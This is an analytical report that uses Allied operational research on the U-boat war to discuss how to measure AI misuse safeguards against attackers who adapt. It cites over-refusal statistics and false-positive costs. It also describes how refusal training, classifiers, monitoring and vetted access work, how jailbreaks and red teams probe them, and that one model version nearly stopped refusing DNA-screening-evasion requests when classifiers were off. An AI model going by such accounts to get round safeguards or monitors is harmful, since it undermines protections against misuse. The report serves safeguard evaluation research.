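# Measuring AI misuse safeguards against adapting attackers: methods and lessons from the U-boat war

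## The U-boat war, its analysts, and today's safeguards against AI misuse

A misuse safeguard is anything meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. AI companies test their safeguards before they release a model, and government institutes and outside groups test them too. But a would-be attacker can observe a defence and change methods in response, and the test result then describes methods the attacker no longer uses. Allied navies and air forces faced this problem between 1939 and 1945, when they had to judge whether convoys, escorts, aircraft and radar worked against German submarines whose commanders kept changing tactics. British and American commands recruited scientists to help, and their work became known as operational research, which draws on data and mathematics to advise on how to use existing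 forces, equipment or defences.

### The campaign at sea

Britain depended on food, fuel and weapons that came by sea, and German submarines, or U-boats, set out to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, cared little where a ship went down. In a war diary entry of April 1942, which Timothy Walton quotes in his study of the analysts at Britain's Coastal Command, Dönitz treated enemy shipping as a single whole and wanted his boats wherever they could sink tonnage most efficiently. He had estimated that he needed 300 boats to force Britain into submission, but Germany began the war with 26 that could operate in the open ocean.

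A U-boat of the period was in practice a surface vessel that could dive. The standard 500-ton boat could travel 14,000 miles on the surface at 6 knots, but only about 28 miles underwater at that speed before its batteries ran down. It then had to surface and run its diesel engines to recharge them. Atlantic convoys usually moved at 7 or 9 knots, so a boat that had to dive soon fell behind its target. An aircraft could therefore save a convoy just by appearing overhead and forcing the U-boats to dive.

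A convoy was a group of merchant ships sailing with warships, called escorts, around them. Escorts looked for submerged boats with sonar (the British called it Asdic), which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo from a hull. They attacked mainly with depth charges, explosives that went off at a preset depth. Sonar was of little use against a boat on the surface, and from the summer of 1940 the U-boats attacked on the surface at night. Later they hunted in wolf packs. Dönitz's headquarters strung a line of boats across the expected route, the boat that found the convoy shadowed it, and the others closed in over some 20 hours or more. This required a lot of radio traffic, which Allied codebreakers could read for much of the war, though not for most of 1942. By July 1942, German codebreakers were reading 80 per cent of the messages in the cipher the Allies used for convoys.

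Coastal Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that protected shipping, used some aircraft to cover convoys and others to patrol waters that U-boats had to cross, especially the Bay of Biscay, between their bases in France and the Atlantic. The analysts called each U-boat passage through such an area, outbound or homebound, a transit. Radar let aircraft find surfaced U-boats at night or through cloud, until the Germans fitted search receivers that warned crews of the radar signal. The search receiver was a countermeasure, a device or tactic adopted to defeat a particular measure of the other side.

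Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) divided the U-boat campaign into seven periods in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, their account of the US Navy's analyses. They chose the dates so that U-boat tactics stayed fairly uniform within each period, and each boundary marks roughly when most of the boats had changed their method.

| Dates | What marked the period |
|---|---|
| September 1939 – June 1940 | Submerged attacks by day on ships sailing alone |
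| July 1940 – March 1941 | Surfaced attacks by night on convoys |
| April – December 1941 | First wolf packs; escorts now stay with convoys all the way across |
| January – September 1942 | Heavy sinkings off the east coast of the United States |
| October 1942 – June 1943 | Large wolf packs against North Atlantic convoys |
| July 1943 – May 1944 | Aircraft defeat an attempted comeback; U-boats stay submerged as much as they can |
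| June 1944 – end of the war | Boats with a schnorchel, a breathing tube for running diesels underwater, in British home waters |

In March 1943 the U-boats sank 108 Allied ships and lost 14 boats, by Walton's figures. Just two months later, in May, they withdrew from the Atlantic offensive. They tried again that October and failed.

### The analysts

The physicist Patrick Blackett, who later won a Nobel Prize, brought operational research to Coastal Command in 1941 and then moved to the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy. The group there studied the naval side of the U-boat war, including how a convoy's losses depended on its size. Coastal Command's Operational Research Section continued under several leaders, including the biologist Conrad Hal Waddington, who wrote its history after the war. In mid-1943 the section had four teams of about four people each. Only one worked on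 attacks against U-boats; the others dealt with enemy shipping, aircraft maintenance, and weather and navigation.

The analysts worked mostly from records of flights, sightings and attacks that the squadrons produced anyway, along with information about the enemy from intelligence. They could not give orders, but they wrote reports with recommendations, and the command's officers and the Air Staff decided what to do with them.

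A study of May 1941 illustrates the method. The analysts went through reports of U-boat sightings and found that in nearly 40 per cent of cases the boat was already diving when the aircrew first saw it. In another 20 per cent only its periscope still showed. So in about 60 per cent of the sightings the U-boat had seen the aircraft first, and that figure leaves out every boat that dived before anyone noticed it. Coastal Command's aircraft were then painted black to defeat searchlights over Germany. The analysts recommended white for the undersides and flanks. Walton credits the change with a 20 per cent improvement in catching boats on the surface, but also notes that the training of U-boat crews was getting worse and may have contributed. No one could separate the effect of the paint from that of poorer lookouts from the reports alone.

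Some of the most useful findings were even more basic. In 1941, aircraft sent to protect distant convoys failed to meet them nearly 80 per cent of the time. The remedy was to use better search patterns and the navigational aids that crews already had but neglected.

In the United States, the Navy's antisubmarine unit in Boston asked for a similar group, which started work in April 1942 under the physicist Philip Morse. Its main part soon moved to Washington, to the headquarters of the Commander in Chief of the US Fleet, and from March 1943 it served the Tenth Fleet, the new command in charge of the Navy's antisubmarine operations. Morse also posted his people to bases around the Atlantic, from Newfoundland and Trinidad to Casablanca, where they helped organise local statistics and saw how the equipment behaved in use. In Washington the group put the Navy's sightings, attacks and sinkings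 on punched cards and tabulated them by machine. Much of its work consisted of short memoranda, each answering a single question from one officer. Longer studies evaluated new equipment or worked out tactics for the fleet.

The rest of this report uses two terms from this work. A measure of effectiveness is a number analysts use to judge an operation or a defence, such as ships sunk per convoy or U-boats sighted per hundred hours of flying. The sweep rate is the area of sea that a searcher effectively covers in an hour. The analysts calculated it from the contacts that crews actually made. Dividing the sweep rate by the searcher's speed gives the sweep width, which is the effective width of the searched strip. Walton argues that such methods significantly improved Coastal Command's results, though he mostly leaves out the codebreakers' contribution.

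### The layers of a modern safeguard

The AI systems discussed here are large models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. Much of their ability is dual-use, since the skill that finds a flaw in a program so that its owner can repair it can also help an attacker. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, which gives its successor GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in cybersecurity and a "High" rating in biology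 and chemistry.

Every developer of models like these uses more than one barrier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual strategy as defence-in-depth, which means using several imperfect layers so that one may hold where another fails. The first layer listed in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research institute GovAI, is removing dangerous material from the model's training text. Four further layers matter most for testing.

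The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond by looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help with something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". What the model refuses can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

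Filters on inputs and outputs are separate from the model. They are usually classifiers, which are smaller programs or prompted models that sort text into harmful and harmless. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Such filters also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests or users wrongly treated as attacks. Fable 5 produced enough of them that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

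The results of a safeguard test depend on which layers are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the biosecurity group asked several versions of the model for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1 per cent of the requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused every request, so a test of only the complete product would have missed that one layer had almost stopped working. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

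Monitoring can work on a longer timescale than a filter because it can pick out conversations and accounts for human review after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method at Anthropic. After each response, Claude is given a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and it returns a brief verdict with the kind of harm and a priority for reviewers. On Fable 5, this caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Because the comparison is with another classifier, misuse that both missed does not lower these detection rates. Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce ten thousand false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

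Vetted access, the last layer, limits who can use particular models or abilities. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also includes limits on a model's connections to outside systems in this layer. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with added safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos goes only to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic kept the split for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first and then to more network defenders through a programme called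 Daybreak Blue.

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere without filters, monitoring or vetting. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards inside open-weight models as immature, and report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some attempts to remove dangerous knowledge.

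### Attackers and testers

Developers know some of their attackers from experience. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. The model did most of the work. By September 2026, Zhang and colleagues write, criminal groups and hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) were running similar campaigns. These groups differ considerably in money, patience and skill, so a safeguard that stops hacktivists may only delay state-sponsored attackers.

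The evidence for an attacker who wants a biological weapon is of a different kind. GovAI's survey centres on non-state actors who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mount cyberattacks. Three leading developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the new models might help someone make a biological weapon. That finding concerns the models and gives no estimate of how many people are trying to make such a weapon or how they would go about it, so a tester has to assume both.

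Developers do much of the testing. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the harmful help the attacker seeks. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker observes the defence and changes method in response. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to beat earlier versions of GPT and automated attackers that could read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns. It ran these tests without the model's production filters, so the results describe only the refusal layer.

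Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff attack developers' safeguards and also examine models for other dangers. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it evaluated alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and how well people can monitor it. Outside testers often have little time, whereas an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model stays on the market. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

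### The shared problem

Suppose that 90 of every 100 attacks on a model use one method and 10 use another, and that a new filter stops every attack by the first method and none by the second. The filter scores 90 per cent. If everyone who used the first method switches to the second, the score falls to zero, though the filter has not changed. If they give up instead, as the filter's makers wanted, the score also falls to zero, because only attacks by the second method are left to count. The same happens if they move to a competitor's weaker model, which analysts call displacement. In each case the filter has changed the mix of attacks on which its score was measured, and analysts cannot tell from the new score alone which of the three happened.

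A real figure from July 2026 has the same weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had built a new classifier for Fable 5 after a jailbreak that prompted US export controls on the model, and that the classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". The classifier is useful because it closes a known route and forces attackers to look for another. But the 99% figure covers only that technique, which a competent attacker who had read the news would no longer choose.

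Static tests can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's older models score badly on the fixed set of prompts, which the company says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. Differences between old and new models on such a set therefore partly reflect which models the attacks were written against.

In their 1946 preface, Sternhell and Thorndike warned that new weapons and tactics had led to such an interplay of measures and countermeasures that "no other conclusion retains its validity for very long". They held that their tactical principles applied strictly only to the war that had just ended, but thought the methods of evaluation would be of more general interest.

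## Choosing the outcome that counts as success

An evaluation starts with deciding what to count, and the same defence can look useless by one measure and excellent by another. Wartime analysts found a clear example in British merchant ships.

### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, air attacks in the Mediterranean seriously damaged many British merchant ships, so some ships received anti-aircraft guns and crews. The programme was expensive, and the guns were needed in many other places. There was little time to train gunners for merchant ships, and a single gun with barely trained gunners had very little chance of bringing down an aircraft. The argument over whether to continue the programme lasted nearly a year. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951), both veterans of the US Navy's group, describe how analysts settled it using records of the attacks.

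The guns' purpose was to protect the ship, so the analysts compared ships that had fired a gun with ships that had no gun or had not used it. In low-level attacks, the bombing was considerably less accurate against ships that fired, and those ships had a considerably better chance of escaping. The records of dive-bombing attacks showed the same result. The gunners shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, so judging the guns by aircraft shot down would have made them look like a failure. Morse and Kimball put the break-even point at a halving of the chance of being sunk, and they list the guns among the equipment that was worth its cost.

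The comparison was not a controlled trial, so some of the difference may have come from early warning. A crew caught by surprise might never have reached its gun, and a surprised ship would have been easier to hit anyway.

The better measure also depended on pilots wanting to survive. By April 1945 Japanese pilots were deliberately crashing into American ships, and a U.S. Navy (1945) report on these attacks warned that gunfire no longer drove attackers away. An aircraft would almost inevitably hit unless the guns destroyed it or damaged it enough to spoil the pilot's control. The number of aircraft shot down was therefore a good measure of the guns' success against these pilots.

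The unit of measurement matters too, as an Admiralty study of British cruisers shows. Its analysts wanted to know which kind of attack the cruisers most needed protection against. Bombs had caused more than half of all cruiser casualties, counting sunk and damaged ships together. The analysts then counted the months each cruiser was out of service, using 36 months for a sunk ship because building another took about that long. On this measure, a torpedo casualty was about three times as serious as a bomb casualty. Most of the cruisers sunk by bombs had gone down from near misses that damaged the hull underwater. Morse and Kimball concluded that new cruisers should have better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline.

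*How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* (1979) reviews mistakes with such measures from across an analyst's career. It concludes that people go wrong more often by putting too little effort into choosing a measure than by putting in too much.

### Ships saved and U-boats sunk

In *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, the second part of their report, Sternhell and Thorndike argued that anti-submarine warfare existed to keep the oceans usable for the operations that would defeat the enemy. They rejected sinking U-boats as the aim, although sinkings were the obvious thing to count for the Atlantic campaign as a whole. The Allies never had the forces to sink every submarine, and even their highly effective effort did little more than check the growth of the U-boat fleet.

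A defence therefore deserved credit for every way it frustrated a submarine. An aircraft patrolling near a convoy might sight a U-boat early enough for the convoy to turn away. It also forced boats to dive and fall behind, and occasionally sank one. A count of U-boats sunk includes only the last of these effects. It also leaves out any shift to less effective tactics by the surviving boats, which Sternhell and Thorndike thought was often the main effect of an offensive.

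Sinking submarines still mattered, and the two analysts gave a way to convert those sinkings into ships saved. Suppose the average submarine makes ten patrols and sinks two ships on each. A submarine is likely to be about halfway through its life when it is sunk, so it would have made five more patrols, and sinking it saves ten ships. They added that this estimate understates the benefit because crews die with their boats. If crews can expect to survive only four patrols, very few will ever have the experience of ten. Heavy losses also make the remaining crews more cautious, but the analysts did not quantify this effect.

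### Hunting in the Bay or escorting convoys

The conversion from boats to ships bears on a dispute that began in the first months of the war. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, thought the Admiralty was obsessed with defence. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of convoy escort, he pressed for independent groups of ships and aircraft to hunt U-boats across the western approaches to Britain. His opponents wanted those forces to escort convoys.

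Coastal Command later faced a similar choice between patrolling the Bay of Biscay and escorting convoys. The argument for the Bay was that a U-boat sunk there would never again attack a convoy or a ship sailing alone. The argument for escort was that U-boats had to come to the convoys eventually, and an aircraft waiting there could save ships without sinking a U-boat. Morse and Kimball compared patrols, escort and bombing the U-boat bases for the second half of 1942. They measured effort in sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft.

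| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under attack or threat | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The two escort figures differ by a factor of ten because U-boats attacked or threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time. Good intelligence about which convoys were in danger could therefore multiply the value of each flight.

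The Bay figure takes more steps to calculate. A hundred sorties sank about half a U-boat and delayed others by about one U-boat month in total. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month and lasted about ten months, so Morse and Kimball counted each U-boat sunk as eight ships saved. As a check, they used the six months the Germans needed to train a replacement crew and got about six ships. Sinking half a U-boat therefore saved three or four ships, and the delay saved one more.

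This calculation assumes that a sunk boat would otherwise have served for another full average lifetime. Sternhell and Thorndike would have assumed half that, which makes each sunk boat worth four ships and lowers the Bay total to three, the same as routine escort. The right choice depends on how a boat's risk of being lost changed the longer it served. If the risk was the same every month at sea, a boat had another ten months left on average, however long it had already served, so the full lifetime is right. If most boats lasted for about the same number of patrols, half is closer.

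Morse and Kimball did not expect such comparisons to be accurate, so they advised treating two options as equal unless their results differed by a factor of about three. By that rule, operations in the Bay and routine escort were tied, base bombing was behind the Bay, and protecting threatened convoys was far ahead of everything else. They recommended sending a small force to threatened convoys and using part of a larger one in the Bay. They also noted that bombers borrowed from other missions could attack the bases but could not escort convoys.

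The war ended before the analysts could combine their separate studies into one account of the campaign. McCue (1990) set out to complete that work in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* and judged that the search effort in the Bay had been worthwhile. He also modelled a campaign with no Bay patrols, once with U-boats still crossing submerged and once with them crossing on the surface. He needed both versions because the value of the patrols depends on what crews would have done without them, which the sighting records cannot show.

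### Refusals, blocked prompts and banned accounts

AI companies can easily count the requests their models refuse, the prompts their filters block and the accounts they ban. These counts have much the same weakness as the count of aircraft shot down. Suppose one attacker is blocked fifty times, rewording the request each time, and then succeeds, while another gives up after one block. The defence stopped only the second attacker, but the first accounts for fifty of the 51 blocks.

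The number of refusals includes harmless requests that the model misread. The number of banned accounts goes up if more people attack, if reviewers become stricter, or if the same few people keep opening new accounts. It can go down because attackers have left or have learned to avoid notice.

The layers of a safeguard also affect one another's measured performance. If a better filter discourages attackers at their first request, staff who review accounts will find fewer people to ban, and their work will look less productive even though the whole system has improved. The same problem arises in military defence. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) uses a mathematical model to show that cost per enemy destroyed can mislead when the parts of a defence interact.

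One improvement is to score the content of the answer as well as whether the model refused. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions, written by experts, about what a harmful answer would contain. A panel of AI models used these questions to judge whether a reply would help someone do harm beyond what they could easily find elsewhere. A reply that apologises and then gives the dangerous information scores badly on this test, though a simple search for the word "sorry" would count it as a refusal.

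Even a good score for answers doesn't directly measure the harm prevented. The gun analysts had records of many attacks on ships with and without gunfire. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, so any estimate of the harm prevented has to come from modelling.

### From evasion effort to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a model for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on an AI model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases that rely on safeguards. The example relies on safeguards, because the developer already knows that its AI model could help. The UK AI Security Institute,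 where several of the paper's authors work, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim was to find measures, and thresholds on those measures, that a developer can use to decide whether to release a model.

The developer first states the claim it will defend, that releasing the assistant will add no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths per year. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

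Experts then write harmful requests representative of what such a person would need to ask. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The developer records how many requests each red team member has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work.

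Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer handles them separately. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The result is a curve that relates time spent to requests fulfilled, and it contains more information than an attack success rate. Two safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of attempts have the same attack success rate but can have very different curves. An attacker might have to search for a new jailbreak for every question with one safeguard, while the first jailbreak that works on the other is universal, so every later question takes almost no time.

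The next step turns time into risk. Let A(t) be a novice's chance of success after spending time t with an unprotected assistant, and S(t) the chance with a safeguarded one. An unprotected assistant answers Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If the safeguards add E(r) days of evasion work, then

S(r/Q + E(r)) = A(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Experts also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, how many attempts begin each year, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without any AI. The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and by the damage per success, where the average is taken over how long people are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds.

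As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year begin an attempt and each needs 300 answers. An unprotected assistant supplies ten a day, so the work takes 30 days. The red team finds that getting 300 answers past the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. Without AI, the work would take 150 days. Forty per cent of the novices would keep going for 30 days, 10 per cent for 90 and 4 per cent for 150. Anyone who finishes has a 2 per cent chance of success.

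| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.008 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.020 | 0.012 |

The safeguards cut the added risk to a sixth. But if 30 per cent of novices would keep going for 90 days, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.052 successes a year, more than four times as many, with the same red-team result. The estimate depends heavily on attackers' patience, which no test of the safeguards can measure and which Clymer and colleagues leave to expert judgement.

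Their model also fixes the number of attempts, so it leaves out people whom safeguards deter from trying and people who might try because they had heard of a new jailbreak. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It best suits slow routes to harm, because a developer may not be able to respond in time if a few answers or a few days are enough.

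For slower routes, the red team keeps working after release, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough.

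### What the defence costs

This calculation leaves out the harmless requests that the safeguards refuse. A filter that blocked everything would reduce the added risk to zero and pass. Clymer and colleagues recognise the related problem that overly cautious evaluations can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer therefore has to measure a safeguard's drawbacks separately and weigh them against the harm it prevents.

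The Allies had a similar problem with anti-torpedo nets, which merchant ships hung from booms along their sides. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another. They gave about 44 per cent protection overall, given the mix of torpedoes the U-boats carried and the quarter of each ship that the nets left uncovered. But the nets slowed ships and made them burn more fuel, and crews did not always have them out. Of the 25 ships with nets that U-boats torpedoed, only ten were definitely using them. Morse and Kimball report that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships and their cargoes, but that fitting 590 ships had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth. The analysts recommended that no more ships be fitted with nets.

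Convoys could steer around known U-boat positions, but the detours slowed them appreciably. Sternhell and Thorndike therefore pointed out that the U-boats' effort was not entirely wasted even if they sank nothing. If every round trip takes 10 per cent longer, a fleet delivers about 9 per cent less cargo in a year, much as if it had lost 9 per cent of its ships. A count of ships sunk does not include this reduction in cargo. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic* describes a postwar study that compared delivery rates as well as loss rates for ships in convoy and ships sailing alone.

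For AI safeguards, the main drawback of this kind is false positives. Knight and colleagues measured them by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 out of 100 but the highest over-refusal score of the 26 models, at 22. DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78 and almost no over-refusal. Low risk did not always come with high over-refusal, since OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk and only 5 for over-refusal. These models are now old, and the harmless prompts were deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary user would be refused.

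In ordinary use, the number of false positives for each attack caught depends mostly on how rare attacks are. In an invented example, one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, the filter would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 105 for each attack caught.

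The same filter would look excellent in a test where half the requests were attacks, with about 950 right flags for each wrong one. When attacks are rare, catching every attack would only reduce the number of wrong flags for each right one from 105 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce it to about 10. A second check can have a similar effect if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it kept 95 per cent of the right flags and cleared 99 per cent of the wrong ones, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged.

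Figures from deployed systems need the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful (again an invented share), those rates would produce nearly 1,300 wrong flags for each right one. Human reviewers use the flags to decide what to review first, so a wrong flag wastes staff time and takes away some of the user's privacy but does not interrupt the user's work. A mistaken block or ban does more damage. Constantin reported a cut in Fable 5's biology blocks, but calculating a false-positive rate would require knowing how many of the blocked requests were harmless and how many harmless requests got through.

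The share of correct flags can also fall because a filter is working. Suppose nine out of ten attackers in the invented case give up. Attacks are now one request in a million, and the filter produces about 1,050 wrong flags for each right one, ten times as many as before. A company that judged the filter by this ratio would conclude that it had become much worse, even though it was catching the same share of attacks and most attackers had quit.

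## Splitting an attack into steps and estimating each

Once analysts have chosen an outcome to count, they can estimate how often it will happen by dividing the attack into steps and estimating each one. A U-boat had to find a ship, get into position to fire, and hit the ship with a torpedo. Wartime analysts often had good records for one step and poor ones for another, and a defence could work at any step.

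### Contact, approach and hit

*Safety of Independent Shipping*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, works through the steps for a ship sailing alone. The expected number of contacts with submarines is

contacts = D × Q × l / v,

where D is the number of submarines per square mile, Q is a submarine's sweep rate, l is the length of the route and v is the ship's speed. Against a 10-knot ship, a surfaced submarine had a sweep rate of about 150 square miles an hour. With one submarine per million square miles, a million miles of sailing at 10 knots would therefore bring 15 contacts. Loss records gave about ten sinkings for that much exposure, so a U-boat that found a slow, unescorted ship sank it about two times in three.

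Fast ships met U-boats about as often per mile as slow ships did, but the U-boats sank only about a tenth as many of them. The difference arose in the approach. A surfaced U-boat could overtake a 10-knot ship and try again if its first approach failed. It could not overtake a 15-knot ship, so it could attack only if it was already well placed. American submarines had trouble with this step too. In a typical period they attacked only 41 per cent of the lone merchant ships they contacted, though some of the others were not worth a torpedo.

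Estimating each step separately can also show that a defence helps at one step and does harm at another. Anti-torpedo nets, when deployed, roughly halved the chance that an attack would sink the ship, but they also cut its speed by about 17 per cent. A lone 14-knot ship slowed to 11½ knots, which made it easy to chase and multiplied the danger of attack by about 3½. Together, the two effects would have made the ship about 1.75 times as likely to be sunk. Slowing a 10-knot ship added little danger, because U-boats could already catch it.

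### The convoy sum

In the next chapter, *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, the analysts used the same three steps to compare a convoy of 30 ships, which they took as typical, with 30 ships sailing alone.

They began with contacts. Thirty ships in convoy give a U-boat one thing to find instead of 30, but a convoy is visible from further away. In the analysts' example, a U-boat would sight a single ship at 6 miles on average and a convoy of 64 at 23 miles, because in a large convoy some ship is nearly always making smoke. Radar range increased much less. As a compromise they assumed that the range grows with the cube root of the number of ships, n. Grouping the ships then multiplies the number of contacts by

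n^(1/3) / n = n^(−2/3).

For 30 ships this is 0.104, or about a tenth.

The approach was harder to estimate. The analysts expected aircraft to intercept at least half of the approaching submarines, and surface escorts to intercept at least half of those the aircraft missed, so at most a quarter would get through. Multiplying these rates was valid because the second applied only to submarines that had got past the aircraft, but the result didn't account for a large, slow-turning convoy being easier to approach than a lone ship. For that reason, the analysts thought U-boats would succeed about half as often against convoys as against lone ships.

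In the last step the convoy was at a disadvantage, because a torpedo that missed one ship could hit another. Suppose the ships are 140 yards long and follow one another at intervals of 800 yards. A torpedo fired at random from the side has a chance of 140/800, or 0.175, of hitting a ship as it crosses a column. Its chance of a hit in three columns is

1 − (1 − 0.175)³ = 0.44.

A salvo of four torpedoes would score 1.76 hits on average. Not every hit sinks a ship, so the analysts estimated 1 to 1½ sinkings per salvo, compared with ½ to 1 for a salvo at a lone ship. They took the first figure to be about twice the second.

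Multiplying the three steps gives

0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1,

so ships in convoy should suffer about a tenth of the losses of lone ships. The last two factors cancel out, and the whole gain comes from being harder to find.

In early 1942, in the part of the Atlantic under American strategic control, ships in convoy had a loss rate of 4 per cent a month and lone ships 20 per cent. Convoys therefore cut the loss rate to a fifth, which is a large gain, but the calculation predicted a cut to about a tenth. The analysts had allowed that a salvo at a convoy might sink three times as many ships instead of twice as many, but that would raise the predicted convoy loss rate only to about 0.15 times the rate for lone ships.

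### How wolf packs changed the sum

The analysts suggested that wolf packs might account for the gap. Convoys made contacts rare, and the Germans responded by attacking with more boats per contact. Once one U-boat had found a convoy, the rest of the pack no longer had to search at random. If each contact brought in one extra boat on average, the expected loss ratio would double from a tenth to a fifth, which matches the records. If ten boats attacked effectively after every contact, convoys would be no safer than lone ships.

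One extra boat per contact is plausible, since American submarines working in groups of about three made 1.7 times as many contacts as those hunting alone. But the analysts inferred the number from the gap it was meant to explain. They also placed the large North Atlantic packs mostly after September 1942, later than the period these loss rates cover. Another possible explanation is that when convoys began, the slow ships joined them and the faster ones kept sailing alone, which made lone ships look safer and convoys less useful. As the analysts warned, the rough agreement between their calculation and the records does not prove their account of the steps, because an estimate that is too high at one step can hide one that is too low at another.

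Wolf packs helped the Germans much more with contact than with approach. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) points out that the boats converged as a group but then attacked independently, with no commander on the spot. It also traces the 238 torpedoes that ten U-boats took to sea on 17 patrols between November 1942 and June 1943. About 41 per cent never came near a target. Another 47 per cent were aboard boats in packs that attacked convoys, but the crews never fired them. The crews fired only the remaining 12 per cent.

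### The best size for a convoy

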